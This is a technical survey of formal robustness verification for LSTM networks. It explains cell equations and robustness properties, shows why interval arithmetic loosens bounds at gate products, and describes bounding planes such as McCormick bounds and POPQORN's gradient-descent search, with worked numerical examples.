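# Formal verification of LSTM networks: gate products, cell-state propagation and accumulated error

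## LSTM cells and what it means to verify them

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a kind of recurrent neural network. It reads a sequence one element at a time and uses part of what it computes at each step as input to the next. Feed-forward networks, which are simpler and better studied, pass each input through a fixed series of layers and keep no memory of it. Practitioners use LSTMs on speech, text and sensor readings, where the order of the elements matters.

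Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its output stays acceptable for every input in a given set. The set usually consists of all slightly altered versions of one recorded input, because small, deliberate changes can fool these networks. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites attacks with a 100% success rate against the speech-to-text engine DeepSpeech, and illustrates the danger with a recording of the word "stop" that a classifier labels "go" after the sound is slightly altered. A search can fail to find such an alteration even when one exists, whereas a proof shows that the set contains none.

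### The LSTM cell

At step t the cell receives the frame x_t, which is the part of the input for that step, and the hidden state h_(t−1), which the cell output one step earlier. It also holds the cell state c_(t−1), its internal memory. From x_t and h_(t−1) it forms four vectors of weighted sums, the pre-activations, and passes each through a fixed curve:

```
f_t = σ(W_f·[h_(t−1), x_t] + b_f)       forget gate
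i_t = σ(W_i·[h_(t−1), x_t] + b_i)       input gate
o_t = σ(W_o·[h_(t−1), x_t] + b_o)       output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g·[h_(t−1), x_t] + b_g)    candidate
```

The matrices W and vectors b are the learned weights, the same at every step, and σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The cell then updates its two states:

```
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)
```

The symbol ⊙ stands for the Hadamard product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate sets how much of each old memory entry is kept, the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the result leaves the cell. For a single entry with c_(t−1) = 0.5, a forget pre-activation of 2, input and output pre-activations of 0, and a candidate pre-activation of 1, the forget gate is about 0.88, the input and output gates are 0.5, and the candidate is about 0.76.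 The new cell state is 0.88·0.5 + 0.5·0.76 ≈ 0.82, and the new hidden state is 0.5·tanh(0.82) ≈ 0.34.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997 and built its memory around a sum to make training easier. Training a recurrent network sends an error signal backwards through all the steps. In a plain recurrent network, every step multiplies that signal by the recurrent weights and by the slope of the activation function, so over a long sequence the signal tends to vanish or explode. Along the direct path from c_t back to c_(t−1) in the equations above, the signal is multiplied only by the forget gate, so it crosses many steps almost unchanged when that gate is close to 1.

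Every gate entry is a sigmoid value, so it lies strictly between 0 and 1, while tanh values lie strictly between −1 and 1. Each entry of h_t is a gate value times a tanh value, so it stays in (−1, 1) however long the sequence is. The cell state has no such fixed range. Each entry satisfies |c_t| ≤ f_t·|c_(t−1)| + i_t·|g_t|, so its magnitude can grow by up to 1 per step. After T steps from a zero initial state, the gate and tanh ranges alone guarantee only that the entry lies in (−T, T).

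At each step, an LSTM cell computes three gate products for each memory entry: f·c, i·g and o·tanh(c). In terms of pre-activations, the first has the form σ(x)·y and the other two have the form σ(x)·tanh(y). A cell with 64 memory entries that reads 20 frames computes 3,840 gate products. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, attribute the difficulty of verifying such networks to the two state updates, where these products occur.

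### The robustness property

Most work on LSTM verification concerns classifiers. The network reads the whole sequence, a final linear layer turns the last hidden state into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) define the usual property for an original sequence with correct class j and a radius ε. The network is robust there if, for every sequence X whose frames each lie within distance ε of the corresponding original frame, the score F_j(X) of class j is still the highest, so that the margin F_j(X) − F_i(X) is positive for every rival class i.

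Papers define "distance" differently. Under the L∞ norm, each number in a frame may change independently by up to ε, while the L2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the change to the whole frame to ε. Ryou and colleagues apply the limit to the raw audio signal, before the preprocessing that produces the frames, and express it in decibels relative to the loudest sample. On that scale, a perturbation of −80 dB is one ten-thousandth of the peak amplitude. Radii from papers that use different conventions therefore cannot be compared directly.

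The number of frames that may change matters just as much. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the first method to give certified robustness bounds for LSTMs, points out that a barely noticeable attack on a text may alter a single word. To verify robustness against that attack, the verifier lets one frame vary and holds the others fixed. An attacker on a noisy audio channel can alter every frame at once. The inputs available to this attacker include every single-frame change, so a proof for all frames also covers each frame singly, but a proof for one frame doesn't cover joint changes. One-frame problems are also easier for the verifier, because both states of the cell are known exactly up to the altered frame, and a change to the last frame passes through only one step.

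Reported results often include two figures, the certified radius and certified accuracy. The certified radius is the largest ε for which a verifier proves that the classification does not change. It is a lower bound on the smallest change that flips the answer, and a small value can come from either a fragile network or an imprecise verifier. Certified accuracy is the share of tested inputs for which the proof succeeds at a fixed ε. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 20 proofs on 25 sequences, a share of 0.8. The denominator matters when comparing results, since Ryou and colleagues count only inputs that the unperturbed network classifies correctly, which gives a higher share than dividing the same number of proofs by the size of the whole test set.

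Other kinds of properties appear when a recurrent network controls something. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) use properties that cover a bounded number of steps, such as whether a cart will be at most 10 units from the start of its track after five steps. The network's output changes the environment, which supplies the next input, so the analysis must also determine the set of possible inputs.

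### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false, so a proof from a sound verifier is a guarantee. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that is true. An incomplete verifier can still be useful, but it will return "unknown" for some inputs on which the network is robust.

Incompleteness usually comes from over-approximation. Finding the exact set of scores that a set of inputs can produce takes a lot of computation, so the verifier computes a simpler set that certainly contains it. If the correct class scores highest everywhere in the larger set, it also does so everywhere in the exact set. But a point in the larger set where a rival scores higher may be an artefact of the simplification. In a worked example from Lin and Hong, the lower bound on the correct class's score is 0.18 and the upper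 bound on the best rival's is 0.21. Because the two ranges overlap, the method cannot certify the input, although splitting one neuron's range later shows that the classification is safe.

An enclosure that is too small makes verification unsound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on SobolBox, an entrant that samples the network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and treats the range it finds as the output range. Its developer describes the resulting "safe" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, because a value outside the sampled range may exist. The competition penalizes errors heavily, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. Rounding is another source of error. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network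 rounds at every operation, and Ladner and colleagues note that such numerical details can change the classification of cases extremely close to the decision boundary.

### Unrolling, intervals and back-substitution

For sequences of a known length, a recurrent network can be unrolled into an equivalent feed-forward network. Unrolling copies the cell once per time step, gives every copy the same weights, and passes the states from each copy to the next. Akintunde and colleagues define the construction for plain recurrent networks and prove that the unrolled network gives the same output on every sequence of that length. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, calculate that unrolling adds (t − 1)·n neurons for t steps and n memory units. They also recall that verifying even a simple feed-forward network is NP-complete, with worst-case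 time exponential in the number of neurons. An LSTM unrolls in the same way, with two states passing between copies.

Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to propagate a set of inputs through the unrolled network. Each quantity gets a lower and an upper bound, and each operation computes new bounds from the old ones. The method is sound, but it does not track how quantities depend on one another. For example, let x range over [−1, 1], and let a = x and b = x. Both a and b have the interval [−1, 1], so interval arithmetic puts a − b in [−1 − 1, 1 − (−1)] = [−2, 2], even though a − b is always 0.

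Linear bounds keep the dependence because the verifier stores two linear functions of earlier neurons for each neuron, one below it and one above it, instead of two numbers. To bound an expression, the verifier replaces each neuron with its linear bound and repeats this until only the inputs remain, a procedure called back-substitution. In the example, this turns a − b into x − x, which cancels to 0 before any numbers are substituted.

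Linear bounds are no longer exact for nonlinear functions, but they are still tighter than intervals. Let b instead be ReLU(x) = max(0, x), the activation function of many feed-forward networks. On [−1, 1] it lies between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. The true range of a − b is now [−1, 0], while intervals give [−2, 1]. With the linear bounds, a − b is at most x − 0.5x = 0.5x and at least x − (0.5x + 0.5) = 0.5x − 0.5, so the computed range is [−1, 0.5]. The excess width over the true range falls from 2 with intervals to 0.5 with linear bounds.

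In a plain recurrent network, the procedure runs backwards through time, as Ko and colleagues showed and Lin and Hong described in detail. A class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden values, each computed by applying an activation function to a pre-activation.

1. On the known interval of each pre-activation, the verifier draws one line above the curve and one below it.
2. For an upper bound on the score it uses the upper line wherever the weight is positive and the lower line wherever it is negative. The score now lies below a linear function of the pre-activations.
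3. Each pre-activation is itself a weighted sum of the current frame and the previous hidden values. The verifier inserts that sum, collects the new coefficients and treats the previous step in the same way.
4. After the first step only the frames and constants are left. A linear function v·x over all x within distance ε of x_0 in the Lp norm has the maximum v·x_0 + ε‖v‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For L∞ changes, ‖v‖_q is the sum of the absolute coefficients.

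Only the frames that may change contribute ε terms, one per frame. The intervals needed in the first step come from running the same procedure earlier on each pre-activation in turn, so loose bounds at an early step widen the intervals on which all later lines must hold.

Finally, methods differ in what they bound. Lin and Hong bound each class score separately and check that the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for every other class. Ryou and colleagues apply back-substitution to the difference between two outputs. Two scores computed from the same hidden state share much of their variation, as a and b do above, and subtracting one from the other cancels the shared part.

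### Exact verifiers for ReLU networks

Complete verification is possible for recurrent networks with ReLU activations because ReLU is piecewise-linear: it equals 0 on one side of zero and x on the other. A solver can treat each neuron as a choice between two linear cases. When x ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the equation y = max(0, x) is equivalent to

```
y ≥ 0,   y ≥ x,   y ≤ u·δ,   y ≤ x − l·(1 − δ),   δ ∈ {0, 1}
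```

With δ = 1 these constraints force y = x, and with δ = 0 they force y = 0. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solves systems like this, in which some variables must be integers. Solvers based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) cover the same cases through logical search.

Akintunde and colleagues unroll a ReLU recurrent network and pass it to a MILP solver. This method is sound and complete for a bounded number of steps. Hosseini and Lomuscio encode such networks more efficiently in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, and add a sound method for properties without a time limit. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) extend this work to several interacting agents in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*. Their method first runs fast bound propagation, which fixes some of the binary variables before the solver starts.

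Jacoby and colleagues avoid unrolling the network by proving an invariant, a bound on the memory that holds at every step. In their small example, the network adds each input to its memory and applies ReLU, with inputs in [−3, 3]. The property to verify is that the output stays below 16 for the first five steps. The memory entering step t is at most 3(t − 1), so the output is at most 3t. Over five steps it cannot exceed 15, so the property holds. Their tool checks the invariant, and then the property, on a feed-forward network only one neuron larger than the original. Because the invariant over-approximates the memory, the attempt can be inconclusive.

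Tran and colleagues use star sets, each defined by a centre, basis vectors and linear constraints on the vectors' weights. A weighted sum maps a star exactly to another star. At a ReLU whose input can have either sign, the star splits in two, one for each case. With n hidden neurons, p outputs and T steps, the worst case is on the order of 2^(Tn+p) stars. For ten neurons, two outputs and five steps, that is 2^52, or about 4.5 quadrillion. Few inputs come near this limit, and Tran and colleagues report that their exact method was ten times faster than the earlier unrolling tool, and that a sound over-approximate version was 100 to 5,000 times faster than the tools they compared it with. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) also computes exact sets for ReLU networks without unrolling. It encodes the cases as variables that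 are either −1 or 1, and a user can cap the number of these variables and accept an over-approximation for the remaining neurons.

None of this transfers directly to an LSTM. Sigmoid and tanh curve everywhere, so no finite list of linear cases reproduces them. Splitting an interval at zero makes linear bounds on ReLU exact on both halves, but Lin and Hong observe that it only allows tighter bounds for tanh. A verifier could instead replace the curves with many short linear pieces. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) covers star-set algorithms for piecewise-linear activations beyond ReLU. Hosseini and colleagues note that linear pieces can approximate a nonlinear system to any chosen precision and name LSTMs as a possible application, but their experiments use plain recurrent networks. A proof about the approximated network holds for the original only if the verifier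 also accounts for the approximation error, and the number of cases grows with the precision.

The multiplications would remain even then. The product x·y is not piecewise-linear when x and y both vary, however simple each is, and a gate product multiplies two varying quantities at every entry and every step. Ryou and colleagues add that the best bounding planes for these products have no closed-form solution, unlike the best bounding lines for ReLU, sigmoid or tanh alone.

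General-purpose verifiers have begun to accept recurrent networks. The tool descriptions collected by Ladner and colleagues list them among the architectures that α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, and PyRAT, which came third, can handle. There is little evidence of how well they do so. The competition report's overview of network types covers 25 of the 30 benchmarks, and none of those 25 is recurrent. The methods designed for LSTMs are sound but incomplete. They enclose each curve and each gate product in a simpler shape, and the number of inputs they can certify depends largely on how closely that shape fits.

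## Why interval arithmetic fails at the gates

Sigmoid and tanh are both increasing functions, so the range of each on an interval runs from its value at the left endpoint to its value at the right endpoint. Given the exact range of the pre-activation, interval arithmetic therefore computes exact bounds for a single gate or candidate. A gate product has two varying factors, so bounding it requires a separate rule.

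### The product of two intervals

If a lies in [a₁, a₂] and b lies in [b₁, b₂], the rule multiplies the ends in every combination and takes the smallest and largest results:

```
a·b ∈ [min P, max P],   P = {a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₁, a₂b₂}
```

The four numbers in P are the values of the product at the corners of the rectangle [a₁, a₂] × [b₁, b₂]. For a gate in [0.2, 0.8] and a candidate in [−0.5, 0.9], the corner products are −0.1, 0.18, −0.4 and 0.72, so the product lies in [−0.4, 0.72]. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) gives this rule for LSTM gates and counts four multiplications per product. Two are enough, because a gate value is always positive, so the signs of b₁ and b₂ determine which end of the gate's interval gives each bound.

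The interval multiplication rule is exact if a and b vary independently, so that every pair (a, b) in the rectangle can occur. With b fixed, the product is a linear function of a, so its extremes lie at a₁ and a₂. The same holds for b with a fixed, so the extremes over the whole rectangle lie at corners. Because the product is continuous, it also takes every value between them.

In an LSTM most of these pairs can't occur, because all the gates read the same frame and the same hidden state:

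- In i·g, the input gate and the candidate are both functions of x_t and h_(t−1).
- In o·tanh(c_t), the output gate reads x_t and h_(t−1), and the cell has just computed c_t from three other vectors that read them too.
- In f·c_(t−1), the forget gate reads h_(t−1), which the cell computed from c_(t−1) one step earlier.

Ko and colleagues describe the gates as "tightly coupled" and call the resulting difficulty cross-nonlinearity. The factors in a gate product would be independent only in special cases. For example, the input gate and the candidate would be independent if only the current frame varied, each depended on a different feature of that frame, and the perturbation could change each feature separately. An L2 perturbation would couple them even if they depended on different features, because a larger change to one feature reduces how much the other can change.

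The general name for this loss is the dependency problem. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) cites it as the reason interval arithmetic, though it needs little computation, produces very conservative bounds most of the time.

### One variable in both factors

The simplest case is a gate and a candidate with the same pre-activation x, which ranges over [−1.2, 1.2]. The sigmoid then ranges over [0.231, 0.769] and tanh over [−0.834, 0.834], and both intervals are exact. The products of their endpoints are ±0.193 and ±0.641, so interval arithmetic puts σ(x)·tanh(x) in [−0.641, 0.641].

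The true range is about [−0.207, 0.641]. Interval arithmetic gets the upper end right because both factors are largest at x = 1.2. Its lower end is the product of 0.769 and −0.834, but those values require x = 1.2 and x = −1.2 at the same time. The gate is nearly closed where tanh is strongly negative, so the actual minimum is only about −0.207, near x = −0.88.

Narrower input intervals reduce the error, but the bounds can still be much wider than the true range. On [−0.98, −0.78], the rule gives [−0.237, −0.178], a width of 0.059. The true range is [−0.2071, −0.2052], so the computed interval is about 30 times too wide.

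A change in x affects the product σ(x)·tanh(x) through both the sigmoid and the tanh. Near x = −0.88, the sigmoid route contributes a slope of about −0.15 and the tanh route about +0.15, so a small change in x has almost no effect on the product. Interval arithmetic adds the absolute values of these slopes, which gives 0.29. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) generalizes this result: for small perturbations, interval bounds widen by a factor equal to the sum, over all paths through the network, of the absolute products of local derivatives. The true sensitivity is the sum of the same products with their signs, and the difference between the two sums remains however small the perturbation is.

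The addition in the cell update can lose precision too, even when both products are exact. Let the old memory entry and the candidate both equal 0.5, and let the forget and input pre-activations be x and −x. Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the new cell state is

```
c = 0.5·σ(x) + 0.5·(1 − σ(x)) = 0.5
```

for every x. Each product has only one varying factor, so the interval rule bounds it exactly, by [0.116, 0.384] when x is in [−1.2, 1.2]. Adding the two intervals gives [0.231, 0.769] for a number that never changes.

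### A cell with two units

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks*, an earlier version of their work on speech classifiers, use a small cell to show how such losses can defeat a proof. The cell has two units and one input x in [−1.2, 1.2]. Its memory starts at zero, so the forget product vanishes. All pre-activations equal x in unit 1 and z = 0.5x + 1 in unit 2. With subscripts that number the units, not the time steps, the equations are

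```
c₁ = σ(x)·tanh(x)      h₁ = σ(x)·tanh(c₁)
c₂ = σ(z)·tanh(z)      h₂ = σ(z)·tanh(c₂)
```

The network outputs class 2 if h₂ is larger than h₁, so the property to prove is h₂ − h₁ > 0 for every x in the interval.

1. From the previous example, c₁ lies in [−0.641, 0.641]. Applying tanh gives [−0.565, 0.565], and multiplying by σ(x), which is at most 0.769, gives h₁ in [−0.434, 0.434].
2. As x runs over its interval, z runs over [0.4, 1.6]. That puts σ(z) in [0.599, 0.832] and tanh(z) in [0.380, 0.922], so c₂ lies in [0.227, 0.767].
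3. Applying tanh to c₂ gives [0.224, 0.645], and multiplying by σ(z) gives h₂ in [0.134, 0.537].
4. The lower bound on the margin is the lowest h₂ minus the highest h₁, about 0.134 − 0.434 = −0.30.

The property is in fact true. The smallest margin is about +0.10, at x = 1.2, where h₂ = 0.537 and h₁ = 0.434.

| Quantity | Interval arithmetic | True range |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | [−0.64, 0.64] | [−0.21, 0.64] |
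| h₁ | [−0.43, 0.43] | [−0.07, 0.43] |
| c₂ | [0.23, 0.77] | [0.23, 0.77] |
| h₂ | [0.13, 0.54] | [0.13, 0.54] |
| h₂ − h₁ | [−0.30, 0.97] | [0.10, 0.37] |

The interval for the margin contains both signs, so the verifier has to answer "unknown".

The proof fails because of the final subtraction, not the gate products. In unit 2, every factor is positive and increases with x, so the corners that the rule picks do occur, and the intervals for c₂ and h₂ are exact. The upper bound on h₁ is also exact. The network can produce both of the values that decide the property, 0.134 and 0.434, but the first occurs only at x = −1.2 and the second only at x = 1.2. The subtraction combines them even though both units depend on the same input.

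The products loosen the upper bound on the margin. Subtracting the exact ranges of h₁ and h₂ would give an upper bound of 0.60, but the loose lower bound on h₁ raises it to 0.97. The loose bound on h₁ doesn't affect the proof that class 2 wins, but it would prevent the verifier from proving a property such as h₁ > −0.1. That property is true because h₁ never falls below −0.07, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of only −0.43.

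So no improvement to the intervals for h₁ and h₂ can prove h₂ > h₁ here. A verifier that keeps two numbers for each hidden value gets −0.30 at best. It needs bounds that still contain x. On the same input interval, two straight lines are enough:

```
h₁ ≤ 0.196 + 0.200x
h₂ ≥ 0.335 + 0.168x
h₂ − h₁ ≥ 0.139 − 0.032x ≥ 0.10
```

The lines are not very close to the curves in the middle of the interval. At x = 0, the upper line for h₁ is at 0.196, while h₁ is 0. The lines still work because most of the x terms cancel in the subtraction.

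A real verifier has to bound each gate product in terms of its two arguments and then use back-substitution, because it does not have h₁ and h₂ as simple curves in x. Constant bounds are always available, and Ko and colleagues point out that the maximum and minimum of the product on its rectangle are a pair of bounding planes with zero slope. But a constant ends the back-substitution because it contains no earlier neuron to replace. A line keeps one of the two arguments, and a sloped plane keeps both. Ko and colleagues evaluated all three on LSTMs, and their proposed method uses sloped planes.

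### The case for intervals

Intervals remain attractive because they are sound and fast. The verifier makes one pass through the sequence, and the computation per frame does not depend on the sequence length. Back-substitution is slower because each new step requires going back through all the earlier ones, so the total number of steps revisited grows with the square of the sequence length. Interval bounds are also the basis of most certified training, which can produce networks for which these simple bounds suffice.

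A verifier can also recover precision by splitting the input. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) proves that repeatedly halving the input intervals brings the output bounds as close to the true range as desired in a finite number of steps. The verifier can check the pieces in parallel. In the two-unit cell, halving [−1.2, 1.2] still leaves a lower bound of about −0.06 on the margin for [0, 1.2], which is slightly too low to prove the property. With four equal pieces, the lowest bound is about +0.03, so plain interval arithmetic proves the property.

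That example has one input variable. A one-second recording at 8 kHz has 8,000 samples, and if the perturbation can change each one independently, halving every sample's range once produces 2^8000 boxes. A verifier would have to choose carefully which ranges to split.

The hidden state h always stays within (−1, 1), so a verifier can always clip its interval to that range, which keeps the error in h bounded. This is another argument for intervals, but it helps less than it seems to for the cell state and the class margin.

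Each component of the hidden state lies in (−1, 1), but the cell state has no such cap, since c_t goes on to the next step without passing through tanh. Its interval can therefore widen from step to step. Once that interval covers [−3, 3], tanh(c) covers [−0.995, 0.995], and the only bound left on |h| is essentially the upper bound on the output gate. The wide interval for h then goes back into all the gates. Suppose a forget pre-activation has 64 recurrent weights of size 0.1 and nothing is known about the hidden state beyond its cap. The recurrent part of the sum can be anywhere in (−6.4, 6.4). If the other terms add up to zero, the forget gate can be anywhere between 0.002 and 0.998, which is nearly the sigmoid's full range.

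For the class margin, write w_jk for the weight with which hidden entry k enters the score of class j. The margin of class j over class i is then

```
F_j − F_i = b_j − b_i + Σ_k (w_jk − w_ik)·h_k
```

The bound −1 < h_k < 1 alone guarantees only that the margin lies within Σ_k |w_jk − w_ik| of b_j − b_i. With 64 entries and weight differences of 0.1, that is 6.4 on either side. No choice of weights makes the bound useful on its own, because it holds for every input sequence. If it were enough to prove that class j scores higher than class i, the network could never score class i higher, even on inputs that belong to class i.

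Xie and Alanwar give an extreme example of how uninformative the cap can be. Their LSTM has two hidden units and constant gates, and its input at each step varies within [−ε, ε]. The effect of earlier inputs fades geometrically, so the set of reachable states has a diameter proportional to ε. The interval box for h nevertheless converges to a width of at least 0.94 for every positive ε. Reducing ε only delays this, and the number of steps the box takes to reach half that width grows like log(1/ε).

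Because the gates are constant, no gate product in this LSTM has two varying factors. The extra width comes from the recurrent weights, which have mixed signs. Both hidden values depend on the same past inputs, whose effects partly cancel in the next weighted sum in the true network, but interval arithmetic adds their widths. The example is therefore strong evidence against relying on the cap, but it provides no evidence about multiplication. In the gated networks that Xie and Alanwar trained, interval boxes saturated after a few dozen tokens.

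Xie and Alanwar also show that interval arithmetic does not fail on every model with a memory. In Mamba, a more recent kind of sequence model, each layer multiplies every memory entry by a nonnegative coefficient that does not depend on the memory. They prove that, given intervals for these coefficients and for the new content, carrying the memory from step to step loses no further precision. An LSTM lacks this property because its gates depend on the hidden state.

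### Intervals in speech preprocessing

Ryou and colleagues measured how much precision is lost with intervals on a classifier of spoken digits, using recordings of six speakers. To turn the raw signal into frames, the preprocessing multiplies the samples by a fixed matrix to compute their frequency content, squares the results, combines them into frequency bands with a second matrix, and takes logarithms. Both interval and linear methods must bound the square and the logarithm before the LSTM receives its first frame.

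For a number x in [1, 3], the interval for x² is [1, 9], which has width 8. PROVER, the verifier of Ryou and colleagues, uses the standard linear bounds 4x − 4 and 4x − 3, which are 1 apart everywhere. For a general interval [l, u] of positive numbers, the interval for the square has width (u − l)(u + l), while the gap between the lines is (u − l)²/4. Making the input range ten times narrower shrinks the interval's width roughly tenfold and the gap between the lines a hundredfold. The lines also keep the dependence on x, so later stages can still account for samples that several frequency bands share.

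In the test, Ryou and colleagues replaced the linear bounds for the square and the logarithm with intervals. They used the simpler variant of PROVER, which fixes one lower and one upper plane for each gate product. The percentages refer to recordings that the classifier labels correctly without perturbation.

| Perturbation | Certified with linear preprocessing bounds | Certified with interval preprocessing bounds |
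|---|---|---|
| −90 dB | 86% | 61% |
| −80 dB | 70% | 20% |

At −90 dB, using intervals reduces the share of cases proved by 25 percentage points, a loss of a little under a third of the proofs. At −80 dB, where the allowed change in amplitude is about three times larger, it reduces the share by 50 points, a loss of more than two thirds.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about the gates, because both runs used planes to bound the LSTM's own gate products. It measures the effect of discarding shared dependence before the first gate. Once preprocessing has turned the features into separate intervals, the planes inside the cell cannot recover the relations among the features.

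## Bounding a gate product between two planes

A sloped plane keeps both arguments of a gate product available for back-substitution. To bound σ(x)·tanh(y) from below, the verifier needs three numbers A, B and C such that

```
A·x + B·y + C ≤ σ(x)·tanh(y)   for all x in [x₁, x₂], y in [y₁, y₂]
```

A lower plane lies on or below σ(x)·tanh(y) everywhere in the rectangle given by earlier bounds on x and y, and an upper plane lies on or above it. For the forget product, σ(x)·y replaces σ(x)·tanh(y). Infinitely many planes qualify as lower planes, but most are too low to be useful, so the verifier also needs a measure of tightness.

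The ideal measure of a bounding plane would be the precision of the final class scores. That precision depends on every plane in the network, and Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, call it impractical to compute. Most methods instead minimize the volume between the plane and the surface. Over a rectangle, the volume under a plane equals the rectangle's area times the plane's height at the centre, and the volume under the surface is fixed. The lower plane that leaves the least volume is therefore the highest at the centre. The distance from plane to surface at that point, the central gap, is a convenient number for comparing planes on the same rectangle.

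### McCormick bounds

Suppose first that the two factors are plain variables, s in [s₁, s₂] and z in [z₁, z₂]. The differences s − s₁ and z − z₁ are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying out (s − s₁)(z − z₁) ≥ 0 gives a lower plane for s·z, and the other pairs of endpoints give three more planes:

```
s·z ≥ z₁·s + s₁·z − s₁z₁        s·z ≤ z₂·s + s₁·z − s₁z₂
s·z ≥ z₂·s + s₂·z − s₂z₂        s·z ≤ z₁·s + s₂·z − s₂z₁
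```

These are the McCormick bounds, a standard tool of optimization since the 1970s. The distance from the first lower plane to the product is exactly (s − s₁)(z − z₁). At the centre each difference is half the width of its interval, so

```
central gap = width(s)·width(z) / 4
```

The other three planes have the same central gap, and no bounding plane can have a smaller one. The centre of the rectangle is the midpoint between the corners (s₁, z₂) and (s₂, z₁), so a plane's height there is the average of its heights at those two corners. A lower plane can't exceed the product at either corner, and both lower McCormick planes equal the product at both corners.

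If s = σ(x) and both x and z lie in [−1, 1], the gate s ranges over [0.269, 0.731], a width of 0.462, and z has width 2. At the center of the rectangle, the gap between the product sz and a McCormick plane is 0.462·2/4 = 0.231. The best constant lower bound, −0.731, leaves a gap of 0.731 there, more than three times as large. Halving the widths of s and z quarters the McCormick gap to 0.058, but shrinks the constant bound's gap only roughly in proportion to the widths. Planes are therefore most useful on small rectangles. If the gate can take any value between 0 and 1 and the cell state lies in [−5, 5], the central McCormick gap is 2.5.

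Both lower planes have the same height at the centre, and so does every weighted average of them. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN, notes that all such averages are valid bounds. In the example, the two lower planes are −s + 0.269z + 0.269 and s + 0.731z − 0.731. Their equal-weight average is 0.5z − 0.231, which does not depend on the gate. These three planes tie by volume, but they pass very different coefficients to the earlier steps, so a proof may succeed with one and fail with another.

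### Bounding the factors separately

McCormick bounds contain the gate value s, while back-substitution needs the pre-activation x. One solution is to bound the sigmoid by lines and insert them into the plane. The first lower plane in the example has a coefficient of −1 on s, so it needs an upper line for the sigmoid. The best such line through the left end of the curve is 0.505 + 0.236x, which gives

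```
σ(x)·z ≥ −0.236x + 0.269z − 0.236
```

The central gap grows from 0.231 to 0.236. For σ(x)·tanh(y) on the same square, the verifier has to replace two curves. This construction has a gap of about 0.194, compared with 0.176 for the best plane that treats the product as a whole. Working in parts widens the gap by about 2% in the first case and 10% in the second.

Transformer verifiers must also bound products, because each attention score is a sum of products of "query" and "key" entries. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) bounds each product by one lower and one upper McCormick plane. The example in the α,β-CROWN tutorial uses the same lower plane but the other upper plane, and the volume between the planes is the same either way. Queries and keys are weighted sums of the layer's inputs, so a verifier can substitute these sums into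 the planes without further loss. For softmax, the next operation, the verifier first needs a linear bound on the exponential function and then has to bound products again. In an LSTM, at least one factor of every gate product is the output of a sigmoid or tanh, so researchers have looked for planes that fit the resulting curved surface directly.

### Saddles, domes and bowls

With one variable, a tangent line to a curve that bends upwards lies below it everywhere. The same idea fails for σ(x)·y. The second derivatives of this surface are

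```
∂²/∂x²  = σ(1−σ)(1−2σ)·y
∂²/∂y²  = 0
∂²/∂x∂y = σ(1−σ)
```

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has determinant −(σ(1−σ))². This is always negative, so the surface is saddle-shaped everywhere, curving upwards in some directions and downwards in others. A tangent plane at an interior point cuts through the surface, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The best bounding planes can therefore touch the surface only on the boundary of the rectangle.

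The surface σ(x)·tanh(y) is less uniform. Its Hessian determinant has the same sign as σ(x)·(1 + 3t²) − (1 + t²), where t = tanh(y). The surface is a saddle wherever the gate is at most half open or t is close to 0. When the gate is 0.8, the determinant is positive at t = ±0.8, and the surface is a dome at t = 0.8 and a bowl at t = −0.8. A lower plane may therefore touch the bowl at an interior point, and an upper plane may touch the dome at one. A method has to allow for all three shapes, sometimes within one rectangle.

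On some rectangles, as in the examples above, two opposite corners determine the best central height, but there is no general formula. Ryou and colleagues describe the search for the lower plane of σ(x)·tanh(y) as a constrained problem with six unknowns: the plane's three coefficients, the two coordinates of a point on the surface, and a multiplier for the constraint.

### Finding planes by gradient descent

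POPQORN, the method of Ko and colleagues, solves this problem numerically. For each product, it requires the plane to stay on one side of the surface and adjusts the plane's coefficients by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that most improves the objective.

With these planes, the verifier can extend back-substitution from plain recurrent networks to LSTMs. It still chooses an upper or lower bound by the sign of each coefficient, but it replaces terms twice at each time step. It first uses the planes for o·tanh(c) to bound a class score by a linear expression in the output gate's pre-activation and the cell state. It then uses the planes for f·c_(t−1) and i·g to replace the cell state. After the verifier expands the pre-activations, the expression depends on both c_(t−1) and h_(t−1), rather than on h_(t−1) alone as in a plain recurrent network.

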